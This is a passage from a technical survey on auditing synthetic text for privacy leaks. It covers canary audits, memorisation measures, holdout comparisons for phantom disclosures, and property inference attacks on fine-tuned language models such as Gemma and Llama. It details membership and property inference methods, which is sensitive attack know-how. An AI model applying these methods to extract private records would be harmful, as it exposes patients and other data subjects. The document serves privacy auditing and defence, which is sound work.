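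| 0 | 0.673 | 0.692 | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| all | 0.741 | 0.676 | 10.1% | 3.9% |

A mixed canary had the highest AUC on both datasets, but the gain was modest. With about 500 canaries in each group, chance can move an AUC by about 0.03, so the improvement over fully generated canaries is clear only on SST-2. Mixed canaries were not the best at the strict threshold on either dataset.

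### Training a second model on the synthetic text

The two-word score detects only pairs of neighbouring words. If the canary about clocks makes the synthetic notes mention workshops and craftsmen slightly more often, the score will miss it. Researchers at Google tried to capture such traces by fine-tuning a second language model on the synthetic text. Each trace may be too faint to notice, but training adds them up, as it did with the preference for owls in *Subliminal Learning*. The score of a canary c is

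$$s(c)=\log P_{\text{after}}(c)-\log P_{\text{before}}(c),$$

where the two probabilities are those the second model assigns to the canary after and before training on the synthetic text. Subtracting the second term corrects for canaries that are easy to predict anyway.

The team also found a simpler way to write canaries. A language model chooses each word according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature determines how closely the model follows them. At a temperature of 1 it follows them exactly, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely words more often. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%.

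The researchers asked a model for plausible internal emails from an energy company and sampled them at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. At 0.8 the emails are coherent. Their example at 2 begins like an ordinary trading-floor message and then becomes nonsense, the same structure as the mixed canaries in *The Canary's Echo*. Such emails can be generated with only a suitable prompt, whereas mixed canaries require openings from the private data.

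For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Gemma3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on 465,611 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They wrote 6,000 canaries of each type, planted 3,000 and left out the rest. Each planted canary replaced ten real emails, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second copy of Gemma3 12B on them.

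The number μ summarises how well an attacker can detect planted canaries. It is the distance between the centres of two idealised bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, representing the scores of planted and unplanted canaries. At μ = 0, the two groups are indistinguishable. At μ = 1.35, an attacker can identify 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the unplanted ones.

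The table compares the second model with the two-word score, this time without reference models. The last two columns again use a false positive rate of 1%, at which random guessing would identify 1% of the planted canaries.

| Canaries | μ, two-word score | μ, second model | Identified, two-word score | Identified, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
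| Real opening, generated ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 1.5% | 24.3% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The second model detected far more than the two-word score for every type except random tokens, where the difference was small. The values of μ are somewhat high because the team reports the highest value at any point in the second model's training. With two true bell curves and μ = 2.5, an attacker could identify 57% of the planted canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, far more than the measured 32.7%. The measured percentages are therefore a better guide than μ to how many records an attacker could identify.

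It is unclear whether the second model was trained on the planted canaries, which would make the test circular. The team's pseudocode lists them as an input to that training, but the written description mentions only the synthetic emails. The results fit the written description. The first model, which did train on the canaries, allowed perfect detection of the high-temperature ones, and the second should have done the same if it had trained on them too.

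The researchers also tested whether the second model could reconstruct canaries. They removed the last 10 tokens (words or parts of words) from each 60-token canary and had the model complete the text. They counted the planted canaries it completed with at most five errors, then subtracted the same count for unplanted canaries to allow for endings that were easy to guess. The model completed many more planted canaries than unplanted ones, so someone who knows most of a record could sometimes recover the rest from synthetic emails alone. Reconstruction worked best at a temperature of 0.8, because a model is more likely to reproduce a coherent ending word for word.

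These results weaken one conclusion of *The Canary's Echo*. When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned their model with differential privacy at ε = 8, the AUC of the two-word score fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, and they concluded that differential privacy is a strong defence. But on the Enron emails, the two-word score was also close to chance when the synthetic text leaked a great deal. A near-chance score at ε = 8 is therefore weak evidence that the noise removed the leak.

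The choice of canary can also mislead an auditor. The Google team fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma3 1B, with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, and planted each canary once. When they examined the model directly, only canaries sampled at a chosen temperature gave a μ above 1.35, so an audit with any of the older types would have missed the problem.

The best temperature for sampling canaries also depends on how much of the model the hospital trains. Many developers use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. With the fewest added parameters, Gemma3 1B memorised canaries sampled at 0.8 to 1 most easily. With more added parameters, the best temperature rose to 2, and when the team trained the whole model, even random tokens were fully detectable. Ponomareva and colleagues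 recommend auditing with several sets of canaries, both realistic and extreme.

### Releasing the model or only its text

Publishing the model can never be safer than publishing its output. Meeus and colleagues point out that anyone with the model and the prompts can generate the synthetic data and run every attack that works on that data.

In *The Canary's Echo*, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable in the synthetic text as it was in the model. In the Enron experiment, an attacker with access to the fine-tuned model could identify all of the high-temperature canaries, while an attacker with only 100,000 synthetic emails could identify between a quarter and a third of them at a false positive rate of 1%. A hospital therefore gains real protection by keeping its model private and releasing only the synthetic notes.

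That protection shrinks as the hospital releases more text. When Meeus and colleagues generated up to eight times as many synthetic texts, the two-word score became more accurate, but the similarity scores barely improved. A hospital that publishes new notes from the same model every month should audit all of them together.

Some generators, such as Private Evolution, have no fine-tuned model to release. In this method, a public language model generates candidate texts, and each user's private records count as votes for the candidates most similar to them. The system adds noise to the vote totals and uses the winners to generate the next round of candidates. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited this method with planted users, each with 64 records. They replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts designed to attract the planted user's votes.

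The guarantee in their main experiment was ε = 1.695. When the planted user's records were ordinary text, the lower bound on ε reached at most 0.56 for reviews and 0.68 for tweets. With random strings, it reached about 1.1 on both datasets. Random strings worked poorly in the text audits but worked best here, because this auditor sees the noisy vote totals and the canary does not have to influence any generated text. The results therefore describe what the system's operator could learn, which is more than an outsider could learn from the finished text alone.

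### Limits of planted records

Canaries must be added to the training data before the generator is trained. A hospital that has already fine-tuned its model must either retrain it with canaries or use an audit method that works with real records. Canaries can also make the synthetic data less useful. On SST-2, a classifier trained on synthetic reviews was 91.5% accurate when the generator's training data contained no canaries and 89.3% accurate when it included generated canaries.

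Ponomareva and colleagues prefer to use a single model where possible, but they also suggest training two with identical settings, one with canaries and one without. The auditor tests the first, and the hospital generates its release from the second. This doubles the amount of training and assumes that the canaries do not change how much the model leaks about real patients.

Planting more copies of each canary makes leaks easier to find. When the Google team planted three copies instead of ten, the share of temperature-2 canaries that the second model identified fell from 32.7% to 2.4%. Repetition also makes the results harder to interpret, because the ten-copy result is weak evidence about a patient whose story appears in only one note. It is relevant, though, to a patient whose history every doctor copies into the next note.

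Records that appear only once can still leak. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, inserted unusual real records a single time and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, without differential privacy. The best attack reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 on posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation, and 0.64 on hospital discharge summaries. The scores from *The Canary's Echo* reached only 0.61 to 0.71 on the same records, so an auditor who relied on them would have underestimated the leak.

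These datasets had only 604 to 5,102 records each, and small training sets tend to leak more. Sun and colleagues also tried 32 scores and reported the best one for each experiment. When they chose the scores on separate data, the AUCs on the three more exposed datasets were still 0.76 to 0.79, so most of that leak is real.

Their results with differential privacy, where the best AUCs were 0.52 to 0.65, are harder to distinguish from chance. Each experiment used only 100 synthetic releases, and picking the best of 32 scores on so few could produce an AUC of about 0.6 by luck.

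## Separating copied text from coincidental matches

A canary audit measures how much a generator reveals about invented records. To check for leaks about real patients, an auditor can search the synthetic notes for details from those patients' records. Some matches will be coincidences, so the auditor also needs to know how many matches a generator would produce without copying any patient's record.

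### How researchers count memorised text

Most research on memorisation tests the model itself. Amin and colleagues cite early studies including *The Secret Sharer* (2019) and *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), both led by Nicholas Carlini, and a 2019 paper by Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau on image generators. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest.

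According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google tested the models with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. It counted a continuation as an exact match if all 50 tokens were right, and as an approximate match if it was within an edit distance of 10%, which allows about five wrong tokens.

A memorisation rate means little without its matching rule, because the choice of rule has a large effect. Google counted roughly 24 times as much memorised text under the looser rule. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a looser rule based on shared word sequences about tripled the count for a small fine-tuned model, to 7.2% of passages from a code dataset and 1.9% from a dataset of chatbot conversations.

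Both of Google's rules give a yes or no answer. Researchers usually get it by having the model pick its most likely token at every step, but a synthetic data generator normally samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%. It reproduces the passage every time if it always picks the most likely token, but only about 0.5% of the time (0.9<sup>50</sup>) if it samples.

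*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore measures the chance that a passage appears at least once in n attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, this chance is

$$1-(1-s)^n .$$

In the example, it is about 40% after 100 attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed for a chance of at least P:

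$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-s)} .$$

For a 95% chance, the example needs 580 attempts.

These figures apply when the model starts from the real opening of the passage. The canary experiments showed that it rarely writes such an opening by itself in ordinary notes, so an extraction rate is not the share of patients whose notes will appear in a release.

### Predictable text

A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. Many discharge notes end with a statement that the patient went home in a stable condition, so a model trained on other discharge notes will often produce this ending. To measure how often this happens, researchers need comparable passages that were not in the model's training data.

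In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared how OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, continued passages that were in its training data and passages that were not. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

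| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at 10 tokens can therefore be explained by coincidental matches, which also occur on text the model has never seen. At 50 tokens, the false positive rate comes from a single passage, and the team found that the model had seen its text before.

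To judge one particular passage, Cooper and colleagues compare its probability under the model with the probabilities of the unseen passages. They calculate

$$\frac{1+\text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{1+\text{number of unseen passages}} .$$

If the auditor has 999 unseen passages and four of them score at least as high as the passage being tested, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. An auditor who accepts a 1% false positive rate would conclude that the model had memorised the passage. With only 50 unseen passages, the p-value could not fall below about 2%, so the auditor could never reach that conclusion.

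Using this method at a false positive rate of about 0.1%, the team attributed 2.64% of the 50-token continuations to memorisation, but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Short matches are more common, but each is weaker evidence of memorisation.

A model may never output text that it has clearly memorised. The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author as the unseen text. It counted 68.5% of the book as memorised because those passages had higher probabilities than any in the later novel. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to appear, which at a thousand attempts per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

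*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that counted matches of only five words, using software that splits "don't" into two words. The study reported 243 results for different pairs of books and models. In 24 of them, it classed 20% to 51% of the book as memorised, although no output matched more than 20 words in a row.

### Phantom disclosures

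An auditor of the hospital's notes cannot simply ignore short matches, because a phone number is short however sensitive it is. Amin and colleagues deal with this by comparing two groups of real people. Their method has four steps:

1. The auditor tosses a coin for each patient, which puts all of that patient's notes in either the training data or the holdout data.
2. The hospital runs the generator once, on the training data alone.
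3. The auditor lists the rare details in both groups, such as phone numbers that belong to only one patient.
4. The auditor searches the synthetic notes for these details and counts the matches in each group.

The generator never received the holdout patients' notes, so matches with them are phantom disclosures. Amin and colleagues give three reasons for these matches. The generator may have learned from other patients which area codes are common. It may have learned the format of phone numbers before it was given any hospital data. Or its underlying language model may have been trained on web text that included the person's number. The auditor does not need to know which explanation applies, because a coin toss assigned patients to the two groups, and all three should produce about as many matches in one group as in the other.

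The researchers searched for three kinds of detail:

- Identifiers: names, account numbers and similar details that a Google tool for finding personal data recognised, if they occurred in only one record.
- Word sequences: runs of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one record.
- Meanings: a model converted each record into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. The auditor kept the 5% of records least similar to their ten nearest neighbours, then measured how similar each was to the closest synthetic record. This resembles distance to closest record, but it compares meanings.

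In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on about half of 55,940 invented financial documents containing made-up personal details, then used it to generate 100,000 synthetic documents. The synthetic documents contained 763 of the original documents' unique identifiers, 492 from the training documents and 271 from the holdout documents.

Because the two groups were about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 training matches were probably coincidences too. That leaves about 221 identifiers that the model reproduced because it had trained on them. The comparison does not show which of the 492 these were.

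Amin and colleagues say that phantoms made up over 35% of the matches, but this counts only the 271 in the holdout group. If a similar number of the training matches are also phantoms, coincidence explains about 70% of the total. An auditor without a holdout group could not have known this.

Software generated the identifiers in this dataset and may have drawn names and numbers from a limited range, which would make coincidental matches more likely. A hospital would have to measure the rate of such matches in its own data.

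### The test statistic and its threshold

The auditor also has to decide whether 492 against 271 could be luck. Let ℓ be the number of unique details that appear in the synthetic data, and let d<sub>i</sub> be the number of them that belong to record i. The test statistic T is the number of matches in the training group:

$$T=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{training}} d_i .$$

If the coin puts each record in the training group with probability p, and the generator has learned nothing from the records, T will be about pℓ on average. The auditor rejects this explanation if T reaches the threshold

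$$c_\alpha=p\ell+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i d_i^2}\;,$$

where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%. The second term is the allowance for luck.

In the finance example, pℓ is 381.5. If each of the 763 identifiers came from a different document, the allowance would be about 34 and the threshold about 415. Some documents contributed several identifiers, which increases the allowance. The published results imply a threshold of about 423, well below the observed 492.

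The same count gives a lower bound on ε. If the generator is ε-differentially private (with δ = 0), the chance that a matched detail belongs to a training record is at most

$$q_\varepsilon=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}} .$$

For an even split, this is the same limit that applies to each guess in a one-run audit. The auditor subtracts the allowance for luck from T and divides by ℓ, which gives a cautious estimate A of the training group's share of the matches. Setting q<sub>ε</sub> equal to A and solving gives

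$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{A}{1-A}+\ln\frac{1-p}{p} .$$

For the finance documents, A is (492 − 42)/763, or 0.59, so ε is at least 0.36, a very low bound for a generator with no privacy protection. Even without the allowance for luck, the bound would be only 0.6, because the many coincidental matches bring the training group's share closer to one half. A hospital should therefore not use the bound to measure how exposed the roughly 221 leaked identifiers are.

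### Many matches from a few people

Another experiment produced a far more lopsided count, but the test still could not rule out chance. The team took 100,000 reader comments from *The New York Times* and had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, rewrite about half of them. The rewritten comments contained 1,358 unique word sequences from the training comments and only 10 from the holdout comments.

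One copied passage produces many matches. A run of 20 copied words contains ten sequences of 11 words, nine of 12 words and so on, for 55 matches in all. A run of 50 words contains 355. All of these matches belong to one person, so a single coin toss decided which group they fell in.

The formula allows for this by squaring each d<sub>i</sub>. The published result implies that the matches were as concentrated as if about three commenters had contributed equal shares. If three people were assigned by fair coin flips, all three would land in the training group one time in eight, which is far too often to rule out luck. The threshold is about 1,621, more than the total of 1,368 matches, so the test could not have ruled out chance even if every match had been in the training group.

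The threshold is also stricter than it needs to be, because the inequality behind it has to hold for every possible distribution of matches. Suppose one commenter accounted for half the matches and hundreds of others for a few each. The formula would still give a very high threshold, even though it would be almost impossible for nearly all of those commenters to land in the training group by luck. An auditor could check this by simulating the coin tosses many thousands of times, keeping each person's matches together, and counting how often the training group gets 1,358 or more matches.

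### Counting people instead of matches

Amin and colleagues' second test avoids the problem by counting each person once. The auditor gives every person a score, such as the number of their unique details that appear in the synthetic data, and guesses that everyone above a chosen score was in the training group. As in a one-run audit, ε-differential privacy limits how many of r guesses are likely to be right, here through the binomial distribution

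$$\text{Binomial}\!\left(r,\;\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}\right).$$

The paper's Theorem 3 prints e<sup>ε</sup> here by mistake, but its algorithm and proof have the correct sign.

The formula also works for uneven splits, which matters to a hospital that wants to use most of its patients for training. Suppose it trains on 80% of them. A test that flags people at random will be right 80% of the time, so 80 correct guesses out of 100 are no evidence of a leak. If ε is 1, each guess has at most a 91.6% chance of being right. The chance of 97 or more correct guesses out of 100 is then at most about 2.7%, so an auditor who sees 97 can reject a promised ε of 1.

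On the *New York Times* comments, this test gave a lower bound of 0.65 on ε using word sequences. Counting people therefore revealed a leak that counting matches had not.

### Results for rewritten text

The team applied both tests to rewritten versions of six datasets: the financial documents, the reader comments, LinkedIn job postings, tweets, and two sets of text about invented people, Panorama (online posts) and Panorama+ (personal profiles). The team had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each training record once, with instructions to leave out personal information and avoid repeating exact sentences.

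The first two columns of figures give training and holdout matches. An asterisk means the match count ruled out chance. The last two columns give AUCs for the test based on meaning and for the team's baseline, the canary method of *The Canary's Echo*.

| Dataset | Identifiers | Word sequences | AUC, meaning | AUC, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17 vs 14 | 26,602 vs 1,676* | 0.53 | 0.53 |
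| *New York Times* comments | – | 1,358 vs 10 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Panorama | 37 vs 2* | 8,293 vs 69* | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Panorama+ | 1 vs 1 | 23 vs 20 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Job postings | 116 vs 5* | 4,492 vs 3,753 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Tweets | – | 127 vs 1* | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The job postings show that instructing a model to remove personal information is not enough. The rewritten postings contained 116 unique identifiers from the training group and only 5 from the holdout group, so almost all of the 116 must have come from the originals. The model removed most of the roughly 33,000 unique identifiers in the original postings, but the people whose details remained were still exposed.

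The *New York Times* comments leaked mainly through their meaning. One reader had written that football's governing body would never cancel titles won by Colombian clubs with drug-trafficking owners. The closest rewritten comment made the same argument about the same clubs in different words. A search for copied sentences could easily miss it, but anyone who knew the reader's views could recognise it. When comments were compared by meaning, the AUC was 0.93 and the lower bound on ε was 5.28.

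This result is partly a consequence of the method. Every training comment had its own paraphrase in the release and the holdout comments had none, so a faithful paraphrase will usually be closest to the comment it came from. The AUC also covers only the most unusual 5% of comments. When the team included more ordinary records, the two groups became harder to tell apart in most of the rewritten datasets. Even so, if a hospital paraphrased its notes, its most unusual patients would probably remain recognisable.

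No single kind of detail revealed every leak. The meaning test did little better than chance on the financial documents and Panorama, although both contained many copied word sequences. On the job postings, identifiers were the clearest sign of a leak, and the count of word sequences was inconclusive.

The canary method scored close to 0.5 on every dataset. It tested whether 500 planted records could be distinguished from 500 unplanted ones, whereas the meaning test used unusual real records. The gap between the two columns therefore does not prove that either method is more sensitive on the same records. The new tests need less computation because they run the generator only once, while the canary method also needs four reference models.

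### Results for fine-tuned models

The team also fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the three datasets with invented personal details, first without privacy protection and then with differential privacy at ε = 10. The table again compares identifier matches to the training set with matches to the holdout set.

| Dataset | No privacy protection | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 vs 271 | 15 vs 11 |
| Panorama | 39 vs 16 | 1 vs 2 |
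| Panorama+ | 356 vs 230 | 0 vs 0 |

Without protection, the test ruled out chance on all three datasets. With ε = 10, it found no significant leakage in any of them.

The paper also reports significant leakage of word sequences from two of the unprotected models, but those figures contain an error. For the financial documents, it gives 0.827 as a lower bound on the training group's share of the matches. The observed share was 11,942 out of 20,491, or 58%, and a lower bound cannot be higher than that. The Panorama figures have the same error, so the identifier counts are the safer evidence.

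The results for ε = 10 are encouraging but are based on few matches. Of the 26 identifier matches in the financial documents, at least 21 would have had to come from the training group to rule out chance. Holdout matches also fell from 271 to 11. Reduced memorisation of training records cannot explain that drop, so the protected model probably produced fewer realistic identifiers of any kind. Some of the apparent improvement in privacy may therefore reflect less realistic data.

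Word sequences gave the test more matches, 7,269 against 6,424 in the financial documents. The matches were as concentrated as if they had come from about 280 documents, so the excess of 845 is like getting 53% heads in 280 coin tosses, which is quite ordinary.

The one significant result at ε = 10 came from the canary method on Panorama+, which had an AUC of 0.56. The new tests found no matches to analyse there. Leakage would not contradict the privacy guarantee, since ε = 10 permits a great deal of it. But the AUC was also 0.56 without privacy protection, so the planted and unplanted canaries may have differed by chance from the start.

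### What the comparison depends on

The method works only if the data owner controls the split. An outside researcher who downloads the hospital's synthetic notes does not know which patients were in the training data. The hospital can use records it set aside earlier for another purpose, such as checking the model's accuracy, if it chose them at random. If it held out its newest patients' records instead, a change in how doctors write notes could make the groups differ without any leak.

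The hospital also has to toss the coin once per patient, because tossing it for each note would often put one patient's notes in both groups. A detail learned from a training note could then match a holdout note about the same person, and the auditor would mistake a real leak for a coincidence.

The language model's original training data can also affect the comparison. The reader comments, job postings and tweets in these experiments are all public, so a model may have been trained on records from both groups before the experiment began. This should raise the number of matches in both groups about equally, so it is unlikely to cause a false alarm, but it can hide part of a real leak. The test then measures only the risk added by the hospital's own use of the records. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with their comparison books. They matched *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on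 the Reaping*, which the model had not been trained on, but which quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The poem was almost certainly in the training data, so they removed such quotations.

The most basic limit is that an auditor finds only the kinds of detail the search covers. If a doctor's note describes a patient's unusual accident in eight words, a search for copied runs of 11 or more words will miss it, and a tool that looks for names and numbers will not flag it as personal. A test for similar meaning may also miss it if the rest of the note is routine. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that audits of synthetic data generally assume that leaks appear as copied text or close similarity in meaning. Its alternative, training a second model on the synthetic text, can detect traces spread thinly over many notes.

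Searching for more kinds of detail reduces this risk but adds chances for a false alarm. If the auditor runs three tests and allows each a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 15%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the auditor can allow each test only about 1.7%, which makes real leaks harder to confirm.

### Coincidences that cause harm

A match can harm someone even if the generator never saw that person's record. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA*, describes a Spanish engineer whose phone number the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT gave out as the contact for various businesses. Between August and October 2026, at least eight strangers called or wrote to him. One demanded a refund from an online pharmacy, and another described the gynaecological treatment she wanted, so the error also exposed callers' private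 information.

*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) describes a man who received unwanted calls after the chatbots mistakenly gave out his mobile number. Nobody has established why they chose it. He has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a business, in which case the chatbots may have found it in an old listing. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, suggests that the models may instead have generated it without retrieving it from any particular listing.

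A synthetic medical note could do more damage if it puts a real person's name and phone number beside an invented diagnosis. A reader cannot tell that the match is a coincidence, and the person may never have been a patient at the hospital. Amin and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report both the phantom matches and the excess in the training group to whoever decides on the release. The hospital can largely prevent the problem for phone numbers by replacing every number in the synthetic notes with one from a range reserved for fiction.

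## Inferring confidential facts about a whole dataset

The audits described so far look for traces of individual patients. Property inference instead estimates a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of the hospital's patients who caught an infection on the ward. A release can pass every test for leaks about individuals and still reveal this rate.

Let P(x) be 1 for a record that has the property and 0 for one that does not. The attacker wants to know the share of the n training records that have it:

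$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i).$$

The usual measure of success is the gap, in percentage points, between the estimate and the true share. This error means little unless it is compared with the error of a guess made without the synthetic data. If published figures already show infection rates between 4% and 6% at similar hospitals, an attacker whose estimate is within one point of the truth may have learned nothing new.

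### Counting the output

In the direct attack, the attacker labels each generated record as having the property or not, and uses the share that have it as an estimate of the share in the real data. If the hospital's synthetic table has a column for ward infections, the attacker only has to count. For text and images, the attacker needs a classifier to label the records, and its mistakes distort the estimate. Suppose the true share is 30% and the classifier is right 80% of the time, both for records with the property and for those without it. The estimate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. An attacker who knows these error rates can work backwards to 30%.

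Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, were the first to attack generative models this way. They trained generative adversarial networks on photographs of faces, handwritten digits and a US census table, and set the share of records with the target property at 30% to 70%. With 20,000 generated samples, their estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for the share of men among celebrity faces and 2.9 points for the share of high earners in the census table. The average error was 9.7 points for the share of young people in another set of faces, where the age classifier was only about 80% accurate.

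This attacker saw only the output, as in a data-only audit. In a second version of the attack, the attacker chose the random inputs to the network, using 100 shadow models to find the most informative ones. This version did better only when the attacker could draw very few samples, about 100 to 125, so it adds little against a published release with thousands of rows.

### Learning the share from shadow models

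Counting works only if the generator reproduces the share accurately. A shadow-model attack does not require this. As in the membership attack, the attacker trains shadow models on different datasets, but these vary in the share of records with the property instead of in whether one person's record is present. The attacker then trains a second model to predict the share from features of each shadow model's output, and applies it to the real release.

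Suppose generators trained on data with infection rates of 4%, 8% and 12% produce tables with rates of 2%, 4% and 6%. If the hospital's release shows 5%, the attacker concludes that the true rate is about 10%.

The features need not include the confidential column. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, released five statistics about groups of 100 people from the Adult census data: average age, education and working hours, and the numbers of women and of people who had never married. An attack used these statistics to infer whether 45% or 55% of a group earned over $50,000 and was right 75% of the time. A hospital that deletes the infection column may still reveal the infection rate through columns correlated with infection, such as length of stay.

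### PropInfer: the attacks on language models

*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) presents PropInfer, a benchmark built from ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. To test inference about gender, the researchers fine-tuned models on sets of 6,500 dialogues in which women made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. To test inference about diagnoses, they used 50,000 dialogues, of which 5.10% concerned mental disorders, 12.68% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth. GPT-4o labelled the dialogues, and its labels matched human ones in all 100 gender cases and 97% of the 200 diagnosis cases checked.

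Each model was trained in two ways. In question-answering mode, the model learns to predict only the doctor's answer. In chat-completion mode, it learns to predict the whole dialogue, including the patient's message. Chat-completion mode is closer to the situation of a hospital that wants synthetic notes, because the hospital would train on the full text.

The direct attack gave the model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and had GPT-4o label 2,000 continuations of each. The word-frequency attack used about 35 shadow models, trained on data in which 20% to 80% of patients were women. It measured how often each word appeared in their output and kept the words that best predicted the share of women. For Llama-1 in chat-completion mode, these words included "his", "her" and "female".

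The team also tried two simpler methods. One asked the model what percentage of patients were women. The other used shadow models but replaced word frequencies with each model's perplexity on dialogues with female and with male patients. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over the three shares. The last row is for an attacker who ignores the model and always answers 50%.

| Attack | Llama-1, answers only | Pythia, answers only | Llama-3, answers only | Llama-1, full dialogue | Pythia, full dialogue | Llama-3, full dialogue |
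|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 15.3 | – | 13.0 | 16.4 | – | 12.7 |
| Direct attack | 17.8 | 26.8 | 14.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 20.7 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 18.3 | 7.9 | 14.6 |
| Word frequency | 8.5 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Always 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The direct attack was the most accurate when the models were trained on full dialogues, even though it needs no shadow models or auxiliary data. On Llama-3, 500 generated dialogues were enough to bring its error below 2 points.

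When the models trained only on answers, the direct attack did worse than always guessing 50%. Patients tend to reveal their gender in the question, which these models did not learn to write. With a true share of women of 30%, the average error on Llama-1 was 36.5 points, so the estimates must have been around 66.5%. Before any fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients Llama-1 wrote about were women, so the attack was mostly measuring the share of women in the original model's output.

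Word frequencies did better on the two Llama models but hardly beat the constant guess on Pythia. The attacker also has to know which model the hospital started from. When the team used shadow models trained from Llama-3 to attack the answers-only version of Llama-1, the error was about 20 points at true shares of both 30% and 70%, the same as always answering 50%.

For diagnoses, the team used only the direct attack and questioning the model, because auxiliary datasets that match on several properties at once are hard to build. The next table shows the direct attack's error in percentage points, alongside its error before fine-tuning.

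| Model | Training | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | before fine-tuning | 3.45 | 4.19 | 9.88 |
| Llama-1 | answers only | 2.55 | 3.94 | 7.95 |
| Llama-1 | full dialogue | 1.76 | 1.44 | 6.99 |
| Pythia | before fine-tuning | 1.84 | 9.57 | 9.85 |
| Pythia | answers only | 1.82 | 3.71 | 7.63 |
| Pythia | full dialogue | 1.88 | 1.84 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3 | before fine-tuning | 3.45 | 4.64 | 10.32 |
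| Llama-3 | answers only | 1.43 | 1.80 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3 | full dialogue | 0.63 | 1.82 | 4.59 |

In answers-only mode, the attack worked better for diagnoses than for gender, probably because doctors mention the diagnosis in their replies. But a small error is not always evidence of a leak. Pythia's estimate for mental disorders was just as close before the model was trained on any of the dialogues. When asked for the share of digestive disorders, Llama-1 was off by only 0.2 points, but this was probably luck, because its answers for the other two conditions were off by about 8 to 9 points.

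Childbirth was the hardest property to infer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 generated text about it in only 0.3% of cases, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 and Pythia, both plain base models, generated text about it almost as rarely.

### Whether a property occurs at all

For rare properties, an outsider may only want to know whether the dataset contains any cases. For example, a competitor might want to know whether the hospital has treated anyone with a particular experimental drug. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference on image generators in *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*.

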